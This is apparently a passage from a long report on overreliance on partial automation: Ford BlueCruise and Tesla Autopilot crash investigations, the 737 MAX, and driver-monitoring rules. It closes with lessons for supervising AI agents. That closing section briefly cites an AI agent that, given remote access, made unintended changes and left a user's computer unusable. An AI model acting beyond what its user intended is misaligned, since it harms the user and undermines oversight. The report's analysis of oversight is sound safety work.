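The social media entry is the owners' forum post about the San Antonio crash, and the NTSB inquiry was into the Philadelphia crash. Only three of the 35 reports involved a death, and Ford learned of two of those crashes because someone happened to post about one and the NTSB happened to investigate the other.

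Telematics contributed even less than the table suggests. One of the two telematics entries was a test of a developmental system in a pickup truck, and in the other, the driver told Ford, according to the description. Apart from the 11 reports with no known source, there is no clear case in which telematics alerted Ford to a customer's crash. Ford had not designed its telematics for this purpose, and the cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

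Tesla, by contrast, submitted 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85 per cent of the total from all carmakers. The next highest company submitted 99. Telematics was the source of 83 per cent of Tesla's reports, so much of the gap probably reflects how well Tesla detects crashes. Better detection may not explain all of it, because the remaining 17 per cent is still about 415 reports. Tesla drivers may use the automation for more miles, or they may crash more often per mile, but the data collected under the order do not include the mileage needed to tell which.

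In a study of nine carmakers other than Tesla, 54 per cent of model-year 2023 vehicles had both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, so a lack of equipped cars does not explain the other companies' low crash numbers. The NTSB concluded that companies were probably underreporting Level 2 crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their makers of crashes automatically. That would improve the crash count, but NHTSA would still need mileage data to calculate crash rates.

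### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, shows how much an agency can conclude from crashes alone. According to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, the agency opened the original inquiry in August 2021 because of an accumulation of collisions with emergency vehicles. The investigators therefore started with cases that had already attracted attention for what they had in common.

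They eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two sets. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, event data recorders and the cars' logs in detail. For 510 more, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with video and logs for only some of them. They then sorted the crashes by type:

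| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
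| The car was running a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and excluded the other 489. It had sensible reasons to exclude them, but doing so affects any percentage calculated from the remaining crashes. For instance, removing crashes that were another driver's fault raises the proportion that the Tesla driver could have prevented. The 131 crashes with too little information might also have differed from the rest.

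In 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed set, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 of them, for 5 to 10 seconds in 40, for 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and for less than 2 seconds in 8. So the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 per cent.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the investigation's closing summary, describes all 211 frontal crashes as leaving an attentive driver "adequate time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the agency had published timings for only 109 of them. Depending on the other 102, the hazard could have been visible for 5 seconds or more in anywhere from 28 to 76 per cent of all 211 crashes. The claim is easier to defend for making a crash less severe than for avoiding it, since a driver with 1.5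 seconds may manage to brake a little.

The length of time an object was visible also overstates how much useful time a driver had. A stopped car can be in view well before a driver can recognise that it has stopped, as in San Antonio. The reviewers of the Tesla crashes already knew which object the car would hit.

Even so, NHTSA had strong evidence of a weakness in the design. In the 135 incidents where it could establish the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers crashed despite meeting Autopilot's requirements for showing that they were engaged. Tesla had assumed that a driver who passed those checks would be ready to respond, and dozens of crashes across all versions of the hardware are evidence against that assumption. NHTSA did not need a crash rate to reach this conclusion, and Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023.

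The data do not show that Autopilot made crashes more frequent. Drivers steering by hand also hit things in plain view, often because they are looking elsewhere. A useful comparison group, which NHTSA did not publish, would be Teslas that hit something at similar speeds and on similar roads with Autopilot off. If the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds in 54 per cent of those crashes too, the long visibility times would be typical of inattention in general.

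NHTSA explained why it had not relied on a simple comparison of crash rates. Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18 per cent of US police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed. Owners' complaints would not have made up for the missing data, because NHTSA's closing summary lists only 12 of the 467 crashes in the findings as complaints from owners.

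### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a better way to learn about rescues. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report problems to it in confidence. NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to the system within ten days.

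The system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own crews, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

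A near-miss report can also explain a recovery, which an accident report usually cannot. Suppose a pilot descends with the autothrottle in HOLD, as the Asiana crew did, but notices the falling speed in time. That pilot can say whether the airspeed display, the sound of the engines or a colleague alerted them. Designers would learn both which cues work and which ones people miss.

Counting the reports would not give a rate, because people choose whether to send them. Pilots who have broken a rule have an extra reason to write, since reporting may protect them from a penalty. Unnoticed errors are missing, as they were from Fitts and Jones's collection. NASA warns that the database cannot show how common a problem is, although the number of genuine reports sets a minimum.

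### Watching ordinary drivers for a month

Naturalistic studies avoid some of this selection by recording people's everyday driving. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) used data from 14 people new to partial automation, who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded their faces and hands, the display and the road. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

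The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. Each reminder began with a visual message to apply slight force to the wheel. If the driver did not respond, Autopilot added sounds and could eventually slow the car and lock the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
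|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. Drivers responded sooner, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. When a reminder began, drivers had a hand on the wheel 80 per cent of the time in week 1, but only 43 per cent in week 4. In week 1, therefore, many reminders went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By week 4, more of them went to drivers who had let go.

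In the crashes NHTSA examined in EA22-002, drivers had met Autopilot's requirements and still failed to respond to hazards. Mueller and colleagues watched people learn to meet the same kind of requirement while paying less attention. Their study supports NHTSA's reading of the crashes with evidence that doesn't come from crashes.

Fourteen drivers, twelve of them men, are too few to represent Tesla owners, and the lockout figures depend heavily on one person, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 and did not use their cabin cameras to monitor attention. The researchers analysed drivers' hands and eyes mainly in the seconds around each reminder. A case-control study would also need to sample other moments, since a driver who has just received a reminder is probably less attentive than usual.

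The study also could not measure crash risk. Americans have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles driven. At that rate, 12,161 miles would produce only a few hundredths of a crash.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Researchers need far more cars to compare crash rates, and they must choose what to count. Cicchino (2024), of the IIHS, compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking. According to the NTSB's summary, partial automation did not lower crash rates after adjustment for other factors, including headlight quality. The NTSB cited the result in 2026 when it argued that these systems offer convenience but do not necessarily improve safety.

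Tesla's published figures show more miles between crashes when drivers use Autopilot than when they do not. NHTSA notes that Tesla usually counts only crashes that deploy an airbag or a similar device. This excludes minor crashes both with and without Autopilot, so it does not necessarily bias the comparison. A more serious problem is that drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, and may take over when the driving gets difficult. The figures could therefore favour Autopilot even if it prevented no crashes.

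The IIHS comparison largely avoids that problem because it includes all of a car's driving, whether or not the automation was on, but this can hide a real effect. If owners used the system for 10 per cent of their driving and it halved their crashes during that time, their total crashes would fall by only about 5 per cent. The result is good evidence against a large overall benefit from those early systems, but weaker evidence about their effect while the automation is on. It is weaker still for newer hands-free systems such as BlueCruise, which drivers may use for more of each trip and which monitor drivers differently.

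## Turning findings into design changes and checking that they work

NHTSA did not need a crash rate to conclude that Autopilot's attention checks were too weak, and Ford can start correcting BlueCruise without one. After finding a weakness, a company still has to choose a remedy and check whether it works.

Safety engineers usually prefer remedies that protect people whatever the operator does over those that rely on the operator remembering something. The table lists remedies roughly in that order, using the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

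| Remedy | Example | In its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The car brakes for a stopped vehicle at any speed | Protects a driver who isn't looking | Sensors make mistakes, and braking for nothing is dangerous |
| Limit where the system works | Hands-free driving ends above the speed at which the car can respond to stopped vehicles | Needs no judgement from the driver | Drivers lose a feature they paid for |
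| Improve feedback | The display shows that the car is tracking nothing ahead | Can correct a wrong belief | Does little for a driver who is looking elsewhere |
| Monitor the operator | The car warns a driver who keeps glancing away | Catches inattention whatever its cause | Drivers learn what satisfies the monitor |
| Train | New owners practise with a dummy car on a test track | Gives experience of a rare event | Fades, and misses people who borrow or rent the car |
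| Warn | A line in the manual explains that the car may not stop | Cheap and quick | Works only if the driver reads, remembers and believes it |

The order is a sensible default, but a weak remedy that is available soon can be worth using while engineers build a stronger one. Ford already uses the second remedy in BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways. The NTSB approved of this restriction because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. However, the hands-required version of BlueCruise works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

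Designers can also give the operator more to do. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that let the driver steer along with the automation. Drivers can feel that such a car holds the centre of its lane less precisely, which discourages them from relying on it too much. The method only works when the driver's hands are on the wheel. Conversely, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers did more unrelated tasks with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with the same company's earlier one. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that version 1.4 of BlueCruise stays engaged eight times longer than the first version. Ford presents this as an improvement, and it does make the system more comfortable to use, but it may also make drivers less attentive.

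### Why warnings and manuals are not enough

A warning works best when someone reads it just before making a single choice, such as which fuel to put in a tank. A driver watching a motorway for an hour has to act on the warning the whole time, while every uneventful mile makes it seem unimportant.

In the Mach-E manual, Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and advised against using hand-held devices, but it did not tell them that at high speed, adaptive cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. According to the manual, emergency braking worked up to the car's maximum speed, but darkness could make it less effective. The NTSB found this information somewhat conflicting and could not tell from it whether the system should have braked in the two crashes, and a driver would be unlikely to understand it any better.

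The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, though a clearer manual would help some people. It argues that drivers revise their idea of a system as they use it, and experience of a car that handles straight, quiet roads well can outweigh what they read in the manual. Watching the road may not be enough either. The agency cites a study by Victor and colleagues in which drivers saw a hazard but expected the car to deal with it.

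Warnings inside the car have similar problems. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford tested people with General Motors' rival system before launching its own, and 80 per cent missed critical cues when the system disengaged. A quarter thought the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. In Ford's own studies in 2019, more than half the participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly believed the system would correct a drift out of the lane. Ford changed its displays and the wording of its alerts, and says this dealt with the confusion.

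Owners later reported a different misunderstanding. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) draws on 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, from Fords with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. Among the non-crash reports, the agency identified a trend of complaints that the cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle. Many of these drivers had not expected this and had to brake hard. Crash databases leave out cases like these, where the driver prevented a crash. If the San Antonio driver was relying on the car to slow down, the complaints show that other drivers did the same.

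### The six recommendations of 2026

After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB made six new recommendations. It has no power to enforce them.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | What the NTSB wants | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Transportation Department | Guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that match what the system can do | Without federal guidance, carmakers have left gaps in safety-critical design |
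| H-26-2 | NHTSA | New cars that notify their makers of reportable crashes | Ford learned of these crashes late and by chance |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Event data recorders that store the automation's status, alerts and faults | Investigators depended on data Ford had chosen to record |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, recognises a phone in the line of sight and gives timely alerts | The monitoring failed to deal with distraction in both crashes, and no US standard exists |
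| H-26-5 | Ford | The same improvements in Ford's new vehicles | Brief glances reset the timer, and a phone above the wheel passed as the road |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Emergency braking that stays on during BlueCruise, and tighter limits on speeding | Drivers could switch the braking off, and could set the speed-limiting cruise control 20 mph over the limit |

The NTSB's recommendations match its findings well on driver monitoring but less well on speed. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver had not switched on the speed-limiting cruise control. In Recommendation H-26-6, it asks Ford to make that feature stricter but does not clearly ask Ford to turn it on whenever BlueCruise is running. A stricter limit would not have slowed the Philadelphia car, because the feature was off. The NTSB does mention using such features together in its recommendation to the Transportation Department, but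 guidelines would take longer to affect cars and would not bind Ford. The braking half of H-26-6 is a sensible precaution, but it would not have changed either crash because both drivers had left emergency braking on.

Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles. NHTSA estimates that about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024 have BlueCruise, and neither recommendation would require Ford to update those cars.

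The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had required the Transportation Department to issue a rule on impaired driving technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed that date and was planning to finish analysing public comments by November 2026. Such technology might have done more to prevent the Philadelphia crash than any change to the gaze camera, because it would have acted before the driver reached the motorway.

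The first responses were cautious. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking. Ford also told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That may well be true, but the criticism was of how Ford had designed the system to work. NHTSA replied that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise under way.

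In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the Transportation Department, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days, by mid-July. No detailed public reply from any of them has surfaced. When the NTSB issued its recommendation on data recording, it had already rated NHTSA's response as unacceptable, because the recommendation replaced earlier ones that NHTSA had left undone since 2017.

In December 2026, Dnistran reported that Ford was still selling BlueCruise 1.4, which dates from 2024, and that its latest addition was hands-free towing. Ford may be working on the monitoring without announcing it. But according to Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March that the two crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version.

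### Two rules for the same glances

The change that the NTSB wants most specifically is a timer that does not forget. Ford's system gives its first alert after 5 seconds of continuous looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally restarts the count. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. As the NTSB summarises the October 2025 protocol, the car must detect:

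- a single look away of more than 3 seconds
- repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, with the total returning to zero only after the driver watches the road for 2 seconds
- phone use, including a phone held at the top of the wheel, just below the windscreen

Here are Ford's rule and the accumulating rule applied to the San Antonio driver's last 5 seconds. Both counts start at zero.

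| Where he looked | Length of glance | Ford's count afterwards (alert at 5) | Accumulated count afterwards (alert at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 1.4 |
| Console screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 | 3.0 |
| Console screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 | 4.0 |

Neither rule would have produced an alert from these glances alone. If the pattern continued, Ford's count would never pass 1.6 seconds, while the accumulated count would reach 10 after 12.4 seconds.

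Whether the accumulating rule would have helped in San Antonio depends on where the driver looked during seconds that no device recorded. He looked away for at least 5 seconds before the alert that came 8 seconds before impact, and for 4 of the last 5 seconds, but there is no record of the 3 seconds in between. If he watched the road for 2 of those 3 seconds without a break, the count would have reset to zero and the rule would not have triggered an alert. If he gave the road only the briefest glance, the rule would have triggered an alert about 2.4 seconds before impact, with roughly 260 feet left. That was too late to stop, but perhaps not too late to swerve. An alert could have come much earlier if he had also been glancing back and forth during the unrecorded seconds after his first alert.

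The 3-second limit would have brought the later alert forward by at least 2 seconds, to about 10 seconds before impact, when the Honda was in view and almost 1,100 feet away. But the alert the driver did receive, 8 seconds before impact, also left enough room to stop, and he soon went back to the screen. An earlier alert helps only if the driver looks up for long enough to see what is ahead. For this crash, the most useful part of the European criteria may be the requirement that the driver look at the road for 2 seconds to clear the total.

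A driver could still exploit the stricter rules. Suppose a 0.2-second glance is enough to interrupt the 3-second count. The driver could look away four times for just under 2.5 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and then watch the road for 2 seconds to clear the total. The driver would be looking at the road about 21 per cent of the time, which is five times the minimum under Ford's rule but about the same share as the San Antonio driver in his last 5 seconds.

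The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own driver-monitoring tests in March 2024. They cover how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. The European Union has gone beyond ratings by requiring distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the automation is on. These requirements make it harder to argue that better monitoring is beyond current technology.

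### The price of braking for stopped cars

Better monitoring still relies on the driver to avoid a crash. The stronger remedy is for the car to slow down by itself. Ford's adaptive cruise control does not do this for stationary vehicles above a cut-off speed, which the NTSB gives as 65 mph and NHTSA as 62 mph. Both crashes happened above 70 mph, over either cut-off.

Ford's worry about braking for bridges and signs was reasonable, because radar measures the speed of moving objects well but is prone to false detections of stationary ones.

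Even a tiny error rate can cause many false alarms over enough miles. BlueCruise drivers passed a billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran. If cars passed one bridge or overhead sign per mile and mistook one in a million for a stopped vehicle, they would have braked suddenly for nothing 1,000 times over those miles. The error rate is invented, but it shows why, to judge this fix, Ford would need to weigh the number of stopped vehicles the car would correctly avoid against the number and severity of the false alarms.

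The car could respond to weaker evidence with something milder than full braking. It could sound a warning, because a false warning is less dangerous than braking for no reason. Ford already did this to some extent, but in Philadelphia the software requested the warning only in the last fifth of a second. The car could also ease off the accelerator while its sensors gather more evidence. Alternatively, Ford could leave the sensors unchanged and lower the maximum speed for hands-free driving, which was 80 mph on these cars. Keeping that speed below the cut-off would close the gap completely, but it would make BlueCruise slower than much of the traffic on a road with a 70 mph limit. Some drivers would then switch to the hands-required mode, which worked at up to 113 mph, so Ford would have to limit that too.

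US rules will soon require part of the stronger remedy. From September 2029, most new cars must have emergency braking that avoids hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. Between 62 and about 90 mph the brakes must still come on, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must reduce the impact speed. The NTSB calculates that a car at 62 mph would have to start braking about 146 feet away to stop in time. A car at 74 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would hit at about 39 mph. Using an estimate by Doecke and colleagues, the agency puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact at 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

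That would have helped greatly in San Antonio, but a carmaker could comply with the rule by braking later than the calculation assumes. Euro NCAP now tests how adaptive cruise control approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph). Its results should show how much of Ford's difficulty came from the limits of the technology and how much from a choice about false alarms.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a procedure in place of a fix

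On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the angle of attack was dangerously steep. Software called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. When the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, it pushed the nose down again after 5 seconds. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly.

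Boeing's safety assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The US House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

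Boeing had also tested the assumption under conditions that were too easy. According to a 2019 NTSB report on the certification, Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, the same fault also set off the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, and alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew had to identify the stabiliser problem amid several alarms that suggested other problems, much as the crew of Air France 447 had to interpret a stream of fault messages.

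Another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut the power to the stabiliser's electric motors and reached Jakarta safely. They recorded the airspeed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log, but not the shaking column or how they had regained control. The engineers therefore had little reason to think the aircraft had nearly crashed, and the next crew did not learn that cutting power to the motors had saved it.

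Within days of the accident, Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, knew that one bad sensor could push the nose down repeatedly. On 6 November Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots, and the FAA made its instructions mandatory the next day. Both listed the alerts that might appear and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off the electric motors. Neither named MCAS, though Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA relied on the bulletin to control the risk and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

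On 10 March 2019 the same kind of false reading occurred on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crew had the guidance and followed an important part of it by switching off the motors, but the stabiliser was still well out of position and the engines remained near take-off power. The pilots had to turn the stabiliser back with a hand wheel, which can be extremely hard to move at high speed because of the force of the air on the tail. The first officer tried and said it wasn't working. The crew then seem to have switched the motors back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

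The Ethiopian crew's chances depended on using the electric trim to relieve the forces before switching off the motors, but the bulletin mentioned this option only in a note. The crew also had to recall the whole sequence during a stall warning close to the ground, and airlines had not trained their pilots for this failure in simulators.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian authorities attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued in 2022 that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures for trim and thrust. Both may be right about the facts. But for the remedy to be adequate, the FAA needed nearly every crew to carry out the procedure the first time, and showing that a crew could have done so doesn't show that nearly every crew would. Three crews are known to have faced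 the fault, and the only one that landed had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree significantly. MCAS now activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training, but the software changes removed most of the hazard, so safety no longer depended on training alone.

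### Tesla's 2023 recall

Tesla's changes left more of the responsibility with the driver. Shepardson reports that in December 2023 the company agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot. NHTSA had found that drivers could pass the system's checks and still fail to respond to hazards. The recall was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to turn on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would lose the feature for about a week.

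Most of these changes improve feedback or monitoring. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict where automatic steering could be used, but Tesla did not confine its system to the highways it was designed for.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a review of the remedy on the same day. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes of cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In May it told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes of updated cars in which Autopilot was believed to have been on. The review was still open in late 2025, with no public decision on whether the recall had been adequate.

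Those 20 crashes do not show that the recall failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles people had driven with the updated software, and even a very good remedy would not prevent every crash. NHTSA can still learn from how they happened. If drivers had again met every requirement while looking away from an obvious hazard, the update would not have fixed the original weakness. If most had received a suspension, or had ignored strong alerts, the remaining problem would be a different one. The optional settings are easier to judge, because a safeguard that drivers can switch off gives the least protection to those most likely to need it.

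### When the same accident happens again

In 2017 Barry Strauch judged that designers had still not resolved the problems Bainbridge described in 1983, and several of these cases fit that judgement. The Everglades crash showed in 1972 how easily a crew could miss a quiet change in an autopilot, and the Royal Majesty grounded 23 years later after a quiet change in a GPS receiver. In March 2019 another person died in a crash in Delray Beach, Florida. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy said the sequence closely resembled the Williston crash of 2016. The two 737 MAX accidents were only 19 weeks apart.

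The reasons differ. The people who designed the ship's receiver may never have learned of aviation's experience. Boeing and the FAA understood the fault but underestimated how urgently they had to remove it. The NTSB published its recommendations between the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, but it could only ask carmakers to act on them. Investigators can address each of these problems by sending a finding to other industries that use similar equipment, stating how many more accidents they expect while a temporary measure is in force, and publishing which companies have and have not acted on a recommendation.

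### Predicting what operators will do

Any remedy relies on a prediction about how people will behave. When Boeing issued its bulletin, it was in effect predicting that nearly every crew would diagnose the fault and correct the trim in time. If Boeing had written that prediction down, it could have tested it by putting a sample of ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with every alarm sounding and counting how many succeeded.

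Counting crashes is usually too slow a way to check whether a design change worked. NHTSA's BlueCruise investigation listed four frontal crashes in which Mach-Es hit stationary or slow vehicles or other objects. If Ford changed the system and two such crashes happened over the next period of equal length, the drop could be due to chance. Even if the true average were still four, two or fewer crashes would occur about 24 per cent of the time. Driver behaviour provides far more data, because drivers look away from the road on every trip.

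A useful prediction names the operators, the situation, what they will do differently, and the result that would count as failure. For an accumulating timer in BlueCruise, Ford could predict that the share of 30-second periods in which hands-free drivers look away for 10 seconds or more would fall by at least half. Half is only an example, but Ford should set its target before seeing the results. Its telematics already report when drivers look away from the road and back, but entries can be missing, as in San Antonio, so Ford would need to check the data against video from a smaller group of volunteers.

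The camera needs a separate test because the telematics would show a driver who hides a phone above the wheel as fully attentive. Ford could repeat the NTSB's trial with phones in several positions and drivers of different heights, then look for the same behaviour in the volunteers' videos.

The measurements should continue for months. Homendy highlighted the month-long study of Tesla drivers because the drivers had learned the sequence of safeguards and found opportunities to do other things. A week-long trial would have missed much of that change. The study used Tesla's software from before the recall, so repeating it with the updated version would be a fair test of the remedy. If new owners still let go of the wheel more each week and spend more time looking away, the recall has not corrected the behaviour that led to it.

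Ford would also need to check whether drivers are avoiding the remedy. If alerts become annoying, people may cover the camera or switch to a mode with weaker monitoring. Average attention among those still using hands-free mode would then improve because the least attentive drivers had left it. Ford should therefore track the same drivers in every mode, before and after the change, and count the prediction as failed if they look away just as much but in a different mode.

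## Applying the lessons to AI assistants and agents

Ford knows roughly what its customers do with BlueCruise, because the system only drives, but a company that sells a system built on a language model knows much less about how its customers use it. People use AI assistants to answer questions, draft documents or suggest a diagnosis, and then decide what to do with the result. An AI agent also acts, by running code, browsing websites or using someone's accounts, and it may take hundreds of steps between one human decision and the next. The operator is whoever sets the task, checks the result or is supposed to step in.

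Some failures with AI agents seem to resemble those seen with earlier automation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer. The agent made changes the user had not intended and left the computer unusable.

### Four lessons from earlier automation

Researchers were asking how people could work with software agents long before language models existed. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how human teams work. Team members agree to work together, can predict and redirect one another, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Their agreement includes a duty to say when they can no longer do their part.

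Maintaining that shared picture takes work. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure he had noticed it, because the display could not show who had looked at it. Likewise, a warning that an agent posts in a window does not show whether the operator has read it.

Klein and colleagues wanted agents to show their goals, current state and next actions, contrary to advice to make automation barely noticeable. They also wanted people to be able to change an agent's limits while it was running. In their example of a limit signalled too late, an autopilot compensates for ice on one wing, and the crew sees nothing wrong until it can compensate no further. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. They thought the usual remedy, an alarm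 with a fixed threshold, would generally go off too early or too late because the right moment depends on the situation.

Dekker and Woods (2024) focus on the supervisor in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. They call automation "strong" when it has the authority to act by itself and "silent" when people cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. Such automation is dangerous when its data do not match the world, as when MCAS pushed down the nose of a 737 MAX that was flying normally. The program cannot detect the mismatch, so a person has to notice it and intervene. A person who lacks the necessary information or a working control cannot actually supervise the automation.

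| Lesson | Earlier case | What it could mean for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system's state and intentions visible | The Royal Majesty's receiver changed its source of data with one second of chirps | The operator can see which files the agent has changed and what it will do next |
| Let people redirect it | To stop MCAS, the Ethiopian crew had to give up electric trim as well | The operator can pause the agent, narrow its permissions and let it continue |
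| Signal approaching limits early | Uber's software alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact | The agent reports that it cannot do the task as set, before it tries anything unusual |
| Do not count a nominal supervisor as a safeguard | Uber relied on an operator whose attention its managers rarely checked | The company measures whether reviewers catch bad requests |

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats much of this as still needing research. It calls for better ways to help people judge when they can rely on an AI system and turn to other work, and when they should rely on it less or intervene. Its abstract predicted that AI would remain unable to operate adequately on its own in many complex and novel situations. Agents have since become far more capable, but this also means they can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

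In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that computers are not teammates, and that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control instead of trading one for the other. The disagreement makes little difference to the four lessons, since both sides want automation that people can see into and control. It matters more for how operators think, because people often predict what a colleague will do by imagining what they would do in the colleague's place, and Klein and colleagues themselves warned that this usually fails with machines.

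### Wrong advice and routine approvals

In *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens argues that the more of a task people automate, the more the automation helps when it works and the worse they cope when it fails. Dane Morey made a related claim about AI in a July 2025 article summarised on AI Frontiers' *David Woods* page: bad AI predictions tend to make human experts in many fields perform worse.

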